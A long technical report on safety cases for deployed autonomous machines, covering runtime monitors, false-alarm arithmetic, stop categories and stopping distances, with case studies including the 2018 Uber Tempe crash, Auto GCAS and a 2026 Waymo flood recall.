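# Safety cases for stopping, recovering, restarting and giving notice of failures in deployed autonomous systems

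## Safety cases and what changes once a system is in service

Autonomous systems, such as driverless cars, warehouse robots, humanoids and delivery drones, are machines that can make decisions without direct human control. All of them will sometimes have to stop unexpectedly, for example because a sensor has failed or a crowd has filled the street. Somebody then has to retrieve the machine, find out what went wrong, decide whether it may run again, and tell those who need to know. The company operating the machine needs good reasons to believe that all this will go safely, and regulators increasingly ask for those reasons in writing. Companies usually set them out in a safety case.

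*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) uses the common definition of a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of ...", that a system is safe for one stated use in one stated setting. So a case for a robot on the level floor of one warehouse does not support running the same robot on an outdoor ramp. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) traces the idea to the British chemical industry of the 1980s, where the law required companies to report a site's hazards and how they controlled them. The railway, aviation and medical device industries have since adopted it.

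### The parts of a safety case

For example, a warehouse robot might travel at up to 1.5 metres per second among people on foot (the figures here are illustrative). The *claim* is that the robot stops before it reaches a person. The *evidence* is test reports showing that the scanner detects a person 4 metres away, the controller applies the brakes within 0.3 seconds, and the brakes slow the robot by 1.5 metres per second every second.

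The *argument* explains why those three results add up to the claim. While the robot reacts and brakes, the person may be walking towards it, so the scanner has to see at least as far as

d = vt + v²/2a + w(t + v/a)

where v is the robot's speed, t the reaction time, a the braking rate and w the person's walking speed. With w at 1.6 metres per second, the robot covers 1.2 metres and the person about 2.1. The total of 3.3 metres lies inside the scanner's 4, and the claim holds.

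It holds in a *context*, which here includes a dry, level floor. If a roof leak wets the floor and halves the braking rate, the required distance rises to 5.6 metres, and the robot can hit someone even though every component works as intended. The wet floor is a *defeater*, a specific reason why a claim might be false or its evidence inadequate. Some defeaters undermine a test without showing that the claim is false. For example, a test that used only standing adults gives no grounds for confidence about a worker who kneels to pick up a box.

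Wagner and Carlan note that arguments of this kind are inductive, meaning that the premises support the conclusion but don't guarantee it. They call an argument valid if accepting its premises gives enough confidence in the conclusion, and sound if the premises are also true. The leak makes the robot's argument unsound, although the argument is still valid and the document hasn't changed.

A full safety case contains far more claims than this one, so engineers often draw it as a diagram in goal structuring notation (GSN). Claims are called "goals", the reasoning that breaks a goal into smaller ones is a "strategy", and the evidence at the bottom is made up of "solutions", with context attached at the side. The robot's diagram would have one goal at the top, a strategy of arguing separately about detection, reaction and braking, and a test report under each. Hawkins and colleagues also use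 a black square to mark points where the author must supply a further argument, for example that the list of hazards is complete.

### UL 4600 and SACE

The main standard for autonomous vehicles is UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, published by UL Standards & Engagement. It first appeared in 2020, and the current third edition added driverless lorries, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The standard provides criteria for judging a safety case but leaves its layout to the developer, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*. Much of it consists of prompts, which are topics a developer must at least consider, including maintenance, inspection and disposal. It sets no pass mark for driving performance, as The Robot Report's *UL publishes first autonomous vehicle drone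 standard* noted when the first edition came out. The publisher calls the requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable case. Compliance with UL 4600 is therefore evidence that a developer considered the right topics, but someone must still judge whether the developer addressed them adequately.

SACE, from the University of York, applies to autonomous systems of any kind and gives developers a method for building the argument. Its eight stages run from defining where the system will work to verifying the finished design, and each stage produces part of the GSN diagram. The top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. Two claims support it: that the system is safe inside its defined operating context, and that it remains safe when it leaves that context.

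The top claim covers the system's years in service, but Hawkins and colleagues restrict SACE to work that developers do before deployment and place what they call operational safety management outside its scope. Although they expect developers to think ahead about operation and maintenance, a team could follow all eight stages and still have to look elsewhere for evidence about recovery crews, repairs and restarts.

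### Where a system may operate, and where it may stop

SACE's "operating context" overlaps with the operational design domain (ODD), a better-known term from the car industry for the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, that engineers designed a system for. Osborne and Hawkins, in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, list six definitions of ODD from the literature, one of which covers everything a vehicle can meet on the road. They doubt that anyone can trust an ODD as a basis for safety while the meaning varies so much. An ODD can also have too little detail. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office robot whose domain includes "doors". A laser scanner may not detect a glass door, so the description has to include the material.

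A safe state is a condition in which the system's remaining risk is acceptable. For a warehouse robot, that usually means standing still, but McDermid and Parsons (2023) point out in *Introducing Autonomous Systems into Operations* that a drone may be safer if it flies on to an intermediate landing place, or even completes its mission.

For road vehicles, the corresponding term is the minimal risk condition, which *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The appropriate condition depends on the fault and the vehicle's location. In examples from BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, a car with a minor sensor fault on a motorway pulls onto the hard shoulder, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward laser scanner stops where it is.

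A developer who limits a safety case to an operational design domain (ODD) has to show what happens at the edge of that domain. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* treats the minimal risk condition as one means of keeping a vehicle within its domain. It proposes a hierarchy of these conditions because a vehicle with one weak sensor has better options than a vehicle with no steering. Osborne and Hawkins add that some changes in the weather or the machine require only restrictions, so the system can keep operating in a smaller domain.

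### The product's case and the operator's case

McDermid and Parsons start from the situation most operators will face. A university buys a driverless shuttle, or a factory buys an automated pallet mover. The machine arrives with a product safety case and manuals, all written for a range of sites the manufacturer had in mind. If the product is generic, a separate case for this campus or factory is unlikely to exist. The product case may be excellent and still contain nothing about where the radio signal drops out on this site, who holds the keys to the gate, or what the night shift does when the shuttle stops across the fire route.

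An operational safety case covers the system in service, including its operators, procedures, failures and changes. Much of its evidence comes from the operator's safety management system (SMS), the set of processes, responsibilities and habits that an organisation uses to keep its work safe. A typical SMS has four areas: policy and objectives, risk management, checks that the controls work, and training. McDermid and Parsons assume that the site already has an SMS and ask what an autonomous machine adds to it, which they call the "SMS delta".

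They point out that operators monitor these machines over radio links that suffer delays, interference and gaps. The SMS must set the longest gap allowed and specify what the machine does when a gap exceeds it. Whatever the response, the machine must end up in a state from which people can recover it. A remote operator may also mistakenly steer a vehicle towards an obstacle, and the vehicle may disobey to avoid a collision. Procedures must therefore ensure that the operator understands the vehicle's situation before sending a command, and specify which has control when a remote centre, a local handset and the machine's own software all have some authority.

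The most frequent requirement in McDermid and Parsons's paper is the isolation of autonomy, which means switching off the machine's ability to act on its own and checking that it is off. Staff need to do this before they charge, clean or repair the machine. After an accident, they also need to know that nobody at a distant centre can switch autonomy back on by mistake, and McDermid and Parsons want the emergency services to have independent verification before they approach. All of this requires a machine that can report its own isolation. The operating procedure therefore creates a design requirement, and an operator who discovers it after delivery may have no way to meet it. This is why McDermid and Parsons suggest developing the machine and the SMS partly together.

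Manufacturers send new software over the air, sometimes to only part of a fleet, and the behaviour staff expect may change overnight. The SMS needs rules for when an update takes effect, how old and new versions work side by side, how to reverse a bad update, and how to brief the people on site. McDermid and Parsons want agreements with the manufacturer and independent investigators in place before an accident happens, and a procedure for preserving the machine's software and data as they were at the time.

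They derived this list by analysis and report no site that had tried it. The list is better evidence of what an operator can overlook than of how well any one procedure works. Still, a manufacturer could not settle most of the items from a distance.

Wagner and Carlan warn that a safety case that no longer matches the system gives a false sense of safety, so they want "live" cases that engineers revise after each safety-relevant change. To detect when a claim in the case may be false, they attach safety performance indicators to it. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, such as the rate of near misses. When field data cross a threshold, the response may include grounding the whole fleet while engineers find the cause. Both work for Edge Case Research, a consultancy that helped to write UL 4600 and sells services of this kind, which is a reason to discount their enthusiasm somewhat.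 Even so, the robot's wet floor would appear first in operating data, if someone were collecting them.

### Failures in which nothing has broken

The wet floor is also an example of what Henning Butz calls an "operational safety case" in *The Art of Operational Safety Monitoring and Recovery at System Run Time*. By "case" he means a kind of failure situation, not a structured argument. In an operational case, every function performs as specified but the system still behaves erratically, because two functions have conflicting constraints or because the system's state does not fit its surroundings. Butz distinguishes these from "functional safety cases", in which a component fails, a signal is false, or the software has a bug. Engineers can predict most such faults at design time, and the system can usually detect and compensate for them automatically.

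Butz considers failures of this second kind much harder to foresee, even harder to detect while the system runs, and nearly impossible to compensate for automatically. They are gaps in the requirements, and he calls it an illusion that validation could close them all. His text is a short abstract without data, so "nearly impossible" is his judgement. But the distinction is well established. The European Commission's regulation separately defines risks from malfunctions and risks that arise without any system fault, such as a missed detection, fog or foreseeable misuse. McDermid and Parsons describe the same problem in fleets, where machines that each follow their specification can together produce a dangerous situation.

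Automatic protection, which a manufacturer can build in and test, works best against broken parts. When nothing has broken, people have to notice the problem and deal with it. This is a concern for operators because the product safety case covers those people's procedures less than any other part of safety.

Lawmakers have begun to pay more attention to how systems operate in service. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. Their requirements include an audited safety management system for the whole life of the product, continuous monitoring after deployment, and on-board data storage, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the texts rely more on these elements and on the safety case than on pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs'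 *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). However, the duties UN News describes fall on manufacturers, which may not be the companies that run the vehicles. In the United States, the federal road safety regulator was still collecting comments on possible guidance in autumn 2026. Its topics include safety cases, remote assistance and a vehicle's behaviour after a crash, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

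### From detection to restart

The operator's duties in an incident are to detect, stop, recover, repair and restart, in that order, and to give notice throughout. Each duty has its own claim, and the operational safety case has to support all of them.

| Step | Claim that the operator must support |
|---|---|
| Detect | The machine, or a person watching it, recognises in time that it can no longer carry on safely. |
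| Stop | From there the machine reaches a safe state, without creating a worse danger on the way. |
| Recover | People can approach, secure and move the machine, and it cannot start while they do so. |
| Repair | Someone has found the cause, and the remedy removes it without adding a new hazard. |
| Restart | The machine again matches the description in its safety case, and its surroundings are ready for it to move. |
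| Give notice | Everyone who has to act on the failure learns of it soon enough to act. |

The claims depend on one another. In the warehouse example, the robot had 0.7 metres to spare on a dry floor. Robot and person approach each other at 3.1 metres per second, so a quarter-second delay in detection uses up the whole margin, even with good brakes. Recovery depends on how the machine stopped. A crew has to know whether the motors still have power, which differs between the stop categories that machine designers use, and whether the machine stopped where people can work.

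Repair depends on how the vehicle is recovered. A crew in a hurry to clear a road may cut the power or tow the vehicle, and so destroy the record of what its software was doing. The mechanic then has a vehicle that runs normally and no record of why it stopped. Anyone who restarts it is relying on the hope that the fault has gone away. If the fault is in the software, every vehicle running the same version has it, so the decision about whether to restart must cover the whole fleet.

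Notice of a failure cannot wait until the system has restarted, because different people need it at different times. Firefighters need to know that autonomy is off before they reach the vehicle. The manufacturer needs the data before it is lost, and staff need to know about any change in the machine's behaviour before their next shift beside it.

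## How a system decides to stop, and why runtime monitors fail

In the warehouse example, a quarter-second delay in detecting a person uses up the robot's whole safety margin. No human supervisor can react reliably in that time, so the robot needs an onboard runtime monitor, a component that checks the system during operation and decides when to trigger a warning, a fallback or a stop. Safety cases for machines that use machine learning rely heavily on monitors because a developer usually can't prove that a neural network will always steer safely, but may be able to prove that a much simpler system will take over when it doesn't.

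### From sensor reading to fallback

A monitor needs inputs, a test, a switching rule and a fallback controller. Suppose the warehouse robot's monitor runs ten times a second. Its inputs are the robot's speed, the distance to the nearest person, and the command that the main software is about to send to the motors. The test is whether the robot could still stop in time after following that command for a tenth of a second. If so, the switching rule lets the command through. Otherwise, it discards the command and gives control to the fallback controller, which in this case brakes.

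With the figures from the previous section, the robot needs 3.3 metres to stop safely. If a person walking towards it is 3.5 metres away, another tenth of a second at full speed would cut the gap to about 3.2 metres, which is too short, so the monitor brakes now.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes the general theory of runtime assurance. In the Simplex architecture, a common form of runtime assurance, a primary controller does the normal work and may be a neural network or a human pilot. When the monitor detects that a violation is imminent, decision logic switches to a simpler backup controller.

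The test has to account for what will happen next, because a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, but no command can prevent the crash. Hobbs and colleagues therefore define the safe set as the states from which the backup controller can keep the system from ever breaking a rule. This set is smaller than the set of states that break no rule. For a car at speed v and distance d from a wall, with maximum braking deceleration a, the safe set contains the states in which v² ≤ 2ad.

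Engineers can work out the safe set of a simple machine in advance. For a complex one, the monitor simulates the backup manoeuvre at every step and checks that it breaks no rule on the way and ends somewhere known to be safe, such as at a standstill. The monitor passes a command only if the backup would still work afterwards, so, by induction, a backup is available at every later step.

Developers can replace the neural network without repeating the proof, because the proof does not depend on how the primary controller works. However, it relies on a mathematical model of the machine, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee lapses when the real machine deviates significantly from the model. On the wet floor of the earlier example, the monitor would still wait until 3.3 metres to brake, although the robot needs 5.6 metres to stop.

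Control also has to return to the primary controller eventually. An unlatched monitor returns control as soon as the test passes, which can make the machine switch rapidly between the two controllers and wear out its actuators. A latched monitor waits for a separate release condition, such as a person's approval.

### Environment, health and behaviour guards

A distance test requires the person's location. If a neural network supplies it, the monitor also needs a way to detect when the network is unreliable. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) propose three kinds of check, which they call guards, in safety-case templates that the consultancy Adelard wrote for Britain's defence laboratory.

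An environment guard checks whether conditions suit the network. It can be as simple as a photocell that detects when the light is too poor for a drone to fly. A health guard checks for signs that the network is performing poorly. One method makes many copies of an input, alters the features that most influenced the answer, and counts how many still produce the same answer. If small alterations often change the answer, confidence in it should be low. A behaviour guard checks inputs and outputs against limits, such as a maximum speed for the weather.

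Each type of guard can miss some failures. A network may give the same wrong answer for every slightly altered picture of an unfamiliar object, and a health guard would then register high confidence. Behaviour guards need a clear boundary between acceptable and unacceptable outputs, which may be impossible to define for complex behaviour. They can also miss an output that fluctuates erratically within the boundary. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore combine the guards. In their worked example, they build them from conventional software, because a guard that used machine learning might be as hard to verify as the network it checks.

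Depending on the machine, a tripped guard may cause it to correct its course, slow down, halt for a while or abandon the task.

### Auto GCAS and the order of its requirements

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16 fighters in 2014, is a monitor that has saved lives. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the cockpit warning sounded and the instructor shouted over the radio. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

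Its designers ranked three requirements, from first to last: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance.

Auto GCAS must "do no harm", so it must not activate during aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. With a faulty navigation sensor, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The pilot must also be able to interrupt a recovery. These exclusions make sense, but the pilot has no protection while any of them applies, and a safety case that relies on the monitor must account for those periods.

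"Do not interfere" includes staying inactive during landing and letting the pilot switch the system off. The designers also had to define when a recovery counts as interference. They measured how long it starts before the last moment, when a recovery would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers decided that a recovery starting less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment does not interfere, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

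Monitoring is easier for Auto GCAS than for most ground systems, because it compares one predicted path with a stored map of terrain, which does not move.

### How much risk remains

A monitor removes only the hazards that it handles in time. The remaining risk is

residual risk = hazard rate × (1 − p)

where p is the probability that the monitor detects the hazard, decides correctly and acts in time. Suppose that a robot's main software drives towards a person once in 1,000 hours. If the monitor detects 99% of these cases, decides correctly in 99% of those, and its fallback then works in time in 98%, p is about 0.96. One hazard in 25 gets through, or one per 25,000 hours of running. That may sound rare, but a hundred robots that each run 20 hours a day accumulate 25,000 hours in under two weeks.

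The last two factors are easy to neglect. Negri (2026), in *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, analysed a warehouse robot for Amazon Robotics and listed ways it could fail to stop for a person. In one scenario, 15 people and 8 other robots are in view, and the total delay reaches 116 milliseconds even though every component meets its own specification. The proposed requirement is 100 milliseconds in 95% of cases. In another, radio interference blocks an emergency stop command, and the robot cannot detect that one was sent. These scenarios come from analysis, not recorded incidents, but testing the detector alone would reveal neither problem.

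The value of p must also hold for the hazards that actually occur, which are the cases where the main system has already gone wrong. If the monitor uses the same sensor, the same cause may defeat both, which engineers call common-cause failure. Suppose that half the times the main software misses a person, the cause is glare on a laser scanner that also feeds the monitor. The monitor then catches none of that half and 96% of the rest, so p drops to 0.48. The hundred robots now produce an uncaught hazard about once a day instead of once every two weeks. The monitor would still score 99% in a general test with people placed at random.

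Bloomfield and colleagues similarly calculate that if two cameras each miss 15% of vehicles, both will miss the same vehicle only about 2% of the time. If five sensors are each right 90% of the time, their majority vote will be right 99.1% of the time. Both results assume that the sensors fail independently. Rain degrades several sensors at once, but their errors will probably differ, so comparing their outputs may expose the errors. An object missing from the training data is a worse problem, because all the sensors may miss it in the same way and therefore agree.

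The remedies they list are giving the guard a different type of input and running it on a separate computer. If some dependence remains, the safety case should state how much and include it in the calculation. The hazard rate needs the same care, because it changes whenever the manufacturer updates the main software.

### Why most alarms are false

The formula for residual risk leaves out the harm that unnecessary stops cause. A monitor could catch every hazard by stopping the machine permanently, so a developer has to report the monitor's false alarms as well as its detections.

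Suppose a hazard is present in 1 of every 100,000 decisions. A monitor detects 99% of hazards and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the decisions where there is none. Over 100,000 decisions, it produces on average 0.99 true alarms and 99,999 × 0.001, or about 100, false ones, so only about 1 alarm in 100 is real.

At ten decisions a second, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 means a false alarm every 100 seconds. To make even half of the alarms real, the developer would have to cut that rate a hundredfold, to about 1 in 100,000. One way is to wait for three alarms in a row before braking. This removes random errors, but it delays braking by 0.2 seconds, which is most of the warehouse robot's margin. It also doesn't prevent false alarms from a reflective shelf that triggers the alarm at every reading.

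Staff who work beside such a machine will soon want a higher threshold. Suppose raising it cuts false alarms to a tenth and lowers detection from 99% to 90%. A false alarm now comes every 17 minutes, which is a large and immediate improvement for everyone on shift. But the monitor now misses a hazard every 28 hours of running, instead of every 280. Most missed hazards end harmlessly because the person happens to step aside, so the increase in misses may go unnoticed.

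People can also stop using a monitor altogether. Hobbs and colleagues cite a pilot who thought that one false "fly-up", a recovery with no ground in the way, would probably lead pilots to switch Auto GCAS off. This is one person's opinion, but the developers made avoiding nuisance central to the design. The acceptable balance between false alarms and missed hazards depends on the machine. A lift door that reopens when nobody is in the way delays passengers by a few seconds, so its designers can tolerate many false alarms to avoid closing on a person.

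An operator's safety case should therefore treat the threshold as a safety setting and specify who may change it and on what evidence. Otherwise, the monitor in service may differ from the one the manufacturer tested.

### The Tempe crash

Concern about false alarms shaped the design of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The car was a Volvo XC90 with an experimental automated driving system, and a single operator supervised it from behind the wheel. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash. The woman was pushing a bicycle across a lit road at night, away from any crosswalk, as the car approached at about 45 miles per hour.

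| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian. The software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path. |
| 5.2 | The laser scanner detects an unknown object, which the software treats as stationary. |
| 4.2 | The software reclassifies the object as a vehicle, still stationary. |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | The classification alternates several times between vehicle and unknown object. |
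| 2.6 | The software reclassifies the object as a bicycle, again stationary. |
| 1.2 | The software determines that a collision is imminent and that its permitted braking cannot prevent it. |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer. |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time. But whenever the software reclassified her, it discarded her tracking history, including the evidence that she was moving across the road. It also did not predict that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk would cross. It reported no sensor or system fault during the trip. Each classification was a permissible output, so this is the kind of instability that Bloomfield and colleagues say a check on limits can miss. A guard that counted the classification changes might have caught the instability.

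The emergency logic then made things worse by delaying braking. Uber's engineers defined an emergency as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a sharper change in braking than a set limit. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it verified the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when that second began. Uber told the investigators it had added the delay because false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres. In this crash, the delay began 1.2 seconds before impact, which left only 0.2 seconds after it ended.

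After the delay, the car would brake if the permitted braking could still prevent a collision. If not, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. The designers had ruled out hard braking when it could only reduce the force of the impact, so the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour. It had slowed slightly only because it was preparing to turn right.

The real fallback was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and up about 1 second before it. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact. It also described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The probability that a supervisor reacts in time is part of p, and a company has to measure it like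 the other parts. Uber had a camera pointing at its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings.

Uber had also removed two protections. It had cut the number of operators per car from two to one, and it had switched off Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking during automated driving without fully replacing them.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep the tracking history and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when a collision is unavoidable. It also brought back the second operator, began monitoring operators' attention in real time, and made Volvo's systems available again. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. This is plausible, but engineers designed the changes with knowledge of this crash, so it is weak evidence of how the software would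 handle a different unexpected object.

### The flooded road

In a more recent failure, the system detected the hazard but made the wrong decision about it. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The flood swept the car away, but no one was hurt, according to The Washington Times (2026). Electrek (2026) reported that the car ended up in a creek and that this was the second such incident in San Antonio within two weeks.

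Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, describes a defect in which a vehicle on a faster road "may slow but not stop" when it detects a potentially untraversable flooded lane. The recall covered 3,791 driving systems, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect.

Waymo's filing says the car detected the water, so Electrek's conclusion that Waymo's flood detection needed significant improvement seems only partly right. The car may not have been able to judge the depth, in which case the important question is what a car should do when it doesn't know how deep the water is. Stopping for every large puddle on a fast road would risk crashes from behind, which could explain a rule to slow down instead. But this is a guess, because Waymo left the filing's field for the cause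 of the defect blank.

This car detected floodwater and responded to it, so it would have met requirements written in those terms. An operational safety case also needed a requirement that the car would not enter water too deep to cross. Only a test that followed the event from first detection to the car's final position could have supported that claim.

Waymo restricted its fleet the same day, using weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps to exclude times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. Its safety board decided on a recall four days later. The company also suspended service in San Antonio for weeks, its longest shutdown up to then, according to The Washington Times. In its acknowledgement letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the regulator, NHTSA, describes the final remedy as still under development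 and requires an amended report. Later that year Waymo recalled its software again because cars could enter closed freeway construction zones and continue at speed, according to NHTSA.

The April restrictions amount to an environment guard that works on the whole fleet instead of inside each car. Their great advantage is that the car doesn't have to judge the depth of water, but they depend on forecasts and on knowing which roads flood. *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (CBS News, 2026) reports that Waymo suspended service in the Bay Area on 18 November 2026 because of heavy rain and local flooding. By then, several robotaxis had caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded San Francisco streets, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026). The April measures applied to faster roads, so this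 doesn't prove that they had failed, but it does show that a weather restriction has to begin before the water arrives and that a car blocked by a flood holds up the traffic behind it.

### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

Waymo's engineers knew about floods, but other hazards involve things that no one thought to include in the training data, and a neural network may classify these wrongly with high confidence. Out-of-distribution monitors are meant to detect when a scene differs from the training data, without having to identify what is in it.

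One design that Bloomfield and colleagues describe trains the network to produce a confidence value c alongside each prediction P. During training, the scoring uses a blend of the prediction and the true answer T:

cP + (1 − c)T

Suppose the true answer is 1 and the network predicts 0.2. If the network's confidence, c, is 1, the scoring uses 0.2. If c is 0.5, the scoring uses 0.6, which is halfway between the prediction and the true answer. Lowering c therefore improves the score when the network is likely to be wrong, and a penalty for low confidence keeps the network from lowering c on every input. In operation, a low c suggests that the scene is unfamiliar.

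The value c is not a probability, so developers have to find a suitable threshold by testing, and find it again whenever the network changes. In a fleet that receives software over the air, an update that improves driving can leave the monitor with the wrong threshold.

Negri's analysis gives examples of the changes that such a monitor would have to detect in a warehouse. Workers wear yellow vests that the training data did not include. A laser scanner's signal weakens gradually. New lighting reduces the accuracy of perception from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months. The baseline robot does not raise an alarm in any of these scenarios, because it has no monitor for unfamiliar inputs or gradual change and can only run normally or make an emergency stop.

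Negri proposes a separate safety supervisor with graduated responses. When the supervisor detects an unfamiliar input, gradual change or a failing sensor, it must slow the robot to at most 0.5 metres per second within 2 seconds. At its top speed of 2 metres per second, the robot could travel nearly 4 metres in that time, so this measure only limits how long the robot moves fast with unreliable perception. It can't protect a person who is already close, and the design keeps a separate requirement to stop for people within braking distance.

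All of these figures are targets. When Negri presented the design in March 2026, Amazon Robotics had not yet scheduled its 30-day pilot with ten robots or the six-month trial with 120 that would follow, so the figures include no measured detection rate. The eight requirements also set no limit on false alarms. Given the arithmetic above, the pilot should measure the false alarm rate first, because it will largely determine whether warehouse staff leave the supervisor switched on.

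A robot could meet the target of 98% hazard detection over 50,000 scenarios and still miss the hazard in 1,000 of them. Whether that is acceptable depends on which scenarios it misses. If the misses are scattered at random, another layer of protection may catch most of them, but if they all involve people kneeling behind pallets, the robot is unsafe around those people whatever its average detection rate.

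### What a monitor's test results establish

Test results have statistical limits. If a monitor catches 300 staged hazards without a miss, its developer can claim, with 95% confidence, that it detects at least 99% of hazards like those. False alarms are easier to study because they need no staging. To show with the same confidence that they occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 decisions, the developer needs about 300,000 decisions without one, which takes a little over eight hours at ten decisions a second. However, successive readings of the same corridor are nearly identical, so eight hours in one place provides much weaker evidence than 300,000 independent decisions would.

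Both claims cover only conditions like those in the test. For example, Bloomfield and colleagues say the evidence of 2021 might support 60% confidence that a system identifies 95% of traffic lights in the city of Vitoria. Sensors have improved since, but any such result still depends on where the system was tested. Even within Vitoria, the claim was imprecise because the underlying study gave few details of the weather and other conditions. An operator in another city would need new tests, or an argument that the traffic lights and weather there are similar enough to Vitoria's.

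*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, proposes injecting faults and measuring how often, and how quickly, the fallback succeeds. The results carry over only partly to other faults. If a car reliably pulls over after engineers disconnect a camera, that is good evidence that its switching logic and fallback controller work, and the same parts will operate when something else triggers them, but it is no evidence that the monitor will notice snow on the lens. The fallback's results also depend on conditions such as the grip of the road.

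McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, consider it unrealistic to assume that autonomous systems will always stay within their tested conditions, so an operator can't solve the problem by promising that they will. Where there are no test results, the operator can restrict the machine in advance, as Waymo did after the April flood, or set a cautious default, such as low speed, for any scene the monitor can't classify. The operator should also record the conditions of each test, including the lighting, the floor, the number of machines on site and the software version, and repeat the test when one of them changes.

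## How motion is halted and when stopping is itself dangerous

A monitor's stop command has no effect until it reaches the brakes, which then need time and room to work. Engineers know how to make this process very reliable for machines that are safe without power, but many autonomous systems are not. A walking robot that loses power falls over, and a car may come to rest in the path of fast traffic.

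### From the button to the brakes

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens, 2026) divides a stop into detection, evaluation and reaction. For comparison with the robot, it describes a Siemens design for an ordinary emergency stop button. The button acts on two separate circuits, and an input module compares them, so a stuck contact shows up as a mismatch. A safety controller, a computer that checks itself for faults, reads the module and switches off two contactors, the heavy-duty switches that feed the motors. Either contactor can cut the power alone, so the machine still stops if the other one welds shut. On many machines, cutting the power also applies the brakes, because they are spring-loaded and need current to stay released.

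A safeguard can start the same chain without a person. For example, a light curtain projects a row of light beams across an opening and triggers a stop when something interrupts a beam.

Every part of this chain has known failure data, so engineers can calculate how often the chain would fail dangerously. In the Siemens design, detection contributes about 0.9 dangerous failures per billion hours, evaluation 5.0 and reaction 1.5. The total is about one dangerous failure in 15,000 years of continuous running. This figure covers only the equipment, so the stop could still fail because nobody can reach the button or the floor is too slippery for the brakes.

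IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways to stop. Stop category 0 cuts power immediately. Category 1 brings the machine to a stop under power and then cuts the power, while category 2 stops it the same way but leaves the power on. In *ARC-2*, a proposal for governing robots in service, Eide and Holt (2026) argue that the category should be chosen by risk assessment, not by default. A warehouse robot carrying a tall stack of boxes might shed its load in a category 0 stop, so category 1 may suit it better, provided that the motor controller keeps working until the robot is still. Category 2 lets a robot arm hold its position and resume quickly, but anyone who reaches past the arm relies on the controller to keep it still.

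Unlike a protective stop, which is triggered by a safeguard, an emergency stop is started by a person. ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, requires that a single human action can start one and that the stop overrides all other functions. The standard permits only stop categories 0 and 1. According to Eide and Holt, it also states that an emergency stop "shall not be applied as a substitute for safeguarding measures".

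An emergency stop works only if somebody notices the danger, decides to act and reaches the button. If that takes two seconds, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 3 metres before the stopping sequence begins. The person in danger may also be the only one present and may be unable to reach the button. A safety case should therefore rely on safeguards to protect people and treat the button as an addition to them.

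### Stopping distance and separation distance

From the moment the chain starts, the machine travels

d = vt + v²/2a

where v, t and a are again the speed, the delay and the braking rate. The warehouse robot in the earlier examples braked at 1.5 metres per second squared. Suppose that a heavy load cuts this to 1. At 1.5 metres per second, with a delay of 0.3 seconds, the robot travels 0.45 metres before the brakes act and 1.13 metres while braking, or about 1.6 metres in all. It needed only 1.2 metres before.

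Suppose a car is travelling at 29 metres per second (about 65 mph) and brakes at a moderate 4 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.5 seconds. It travels 14.5 metres during the delay and another 105 while braking, or about 120 metres in total. Halving the delay would shorten this distance by 7 metres, while braking twice as hard would shorten it by 53. However, harder braking gives the driver behind less time to react.

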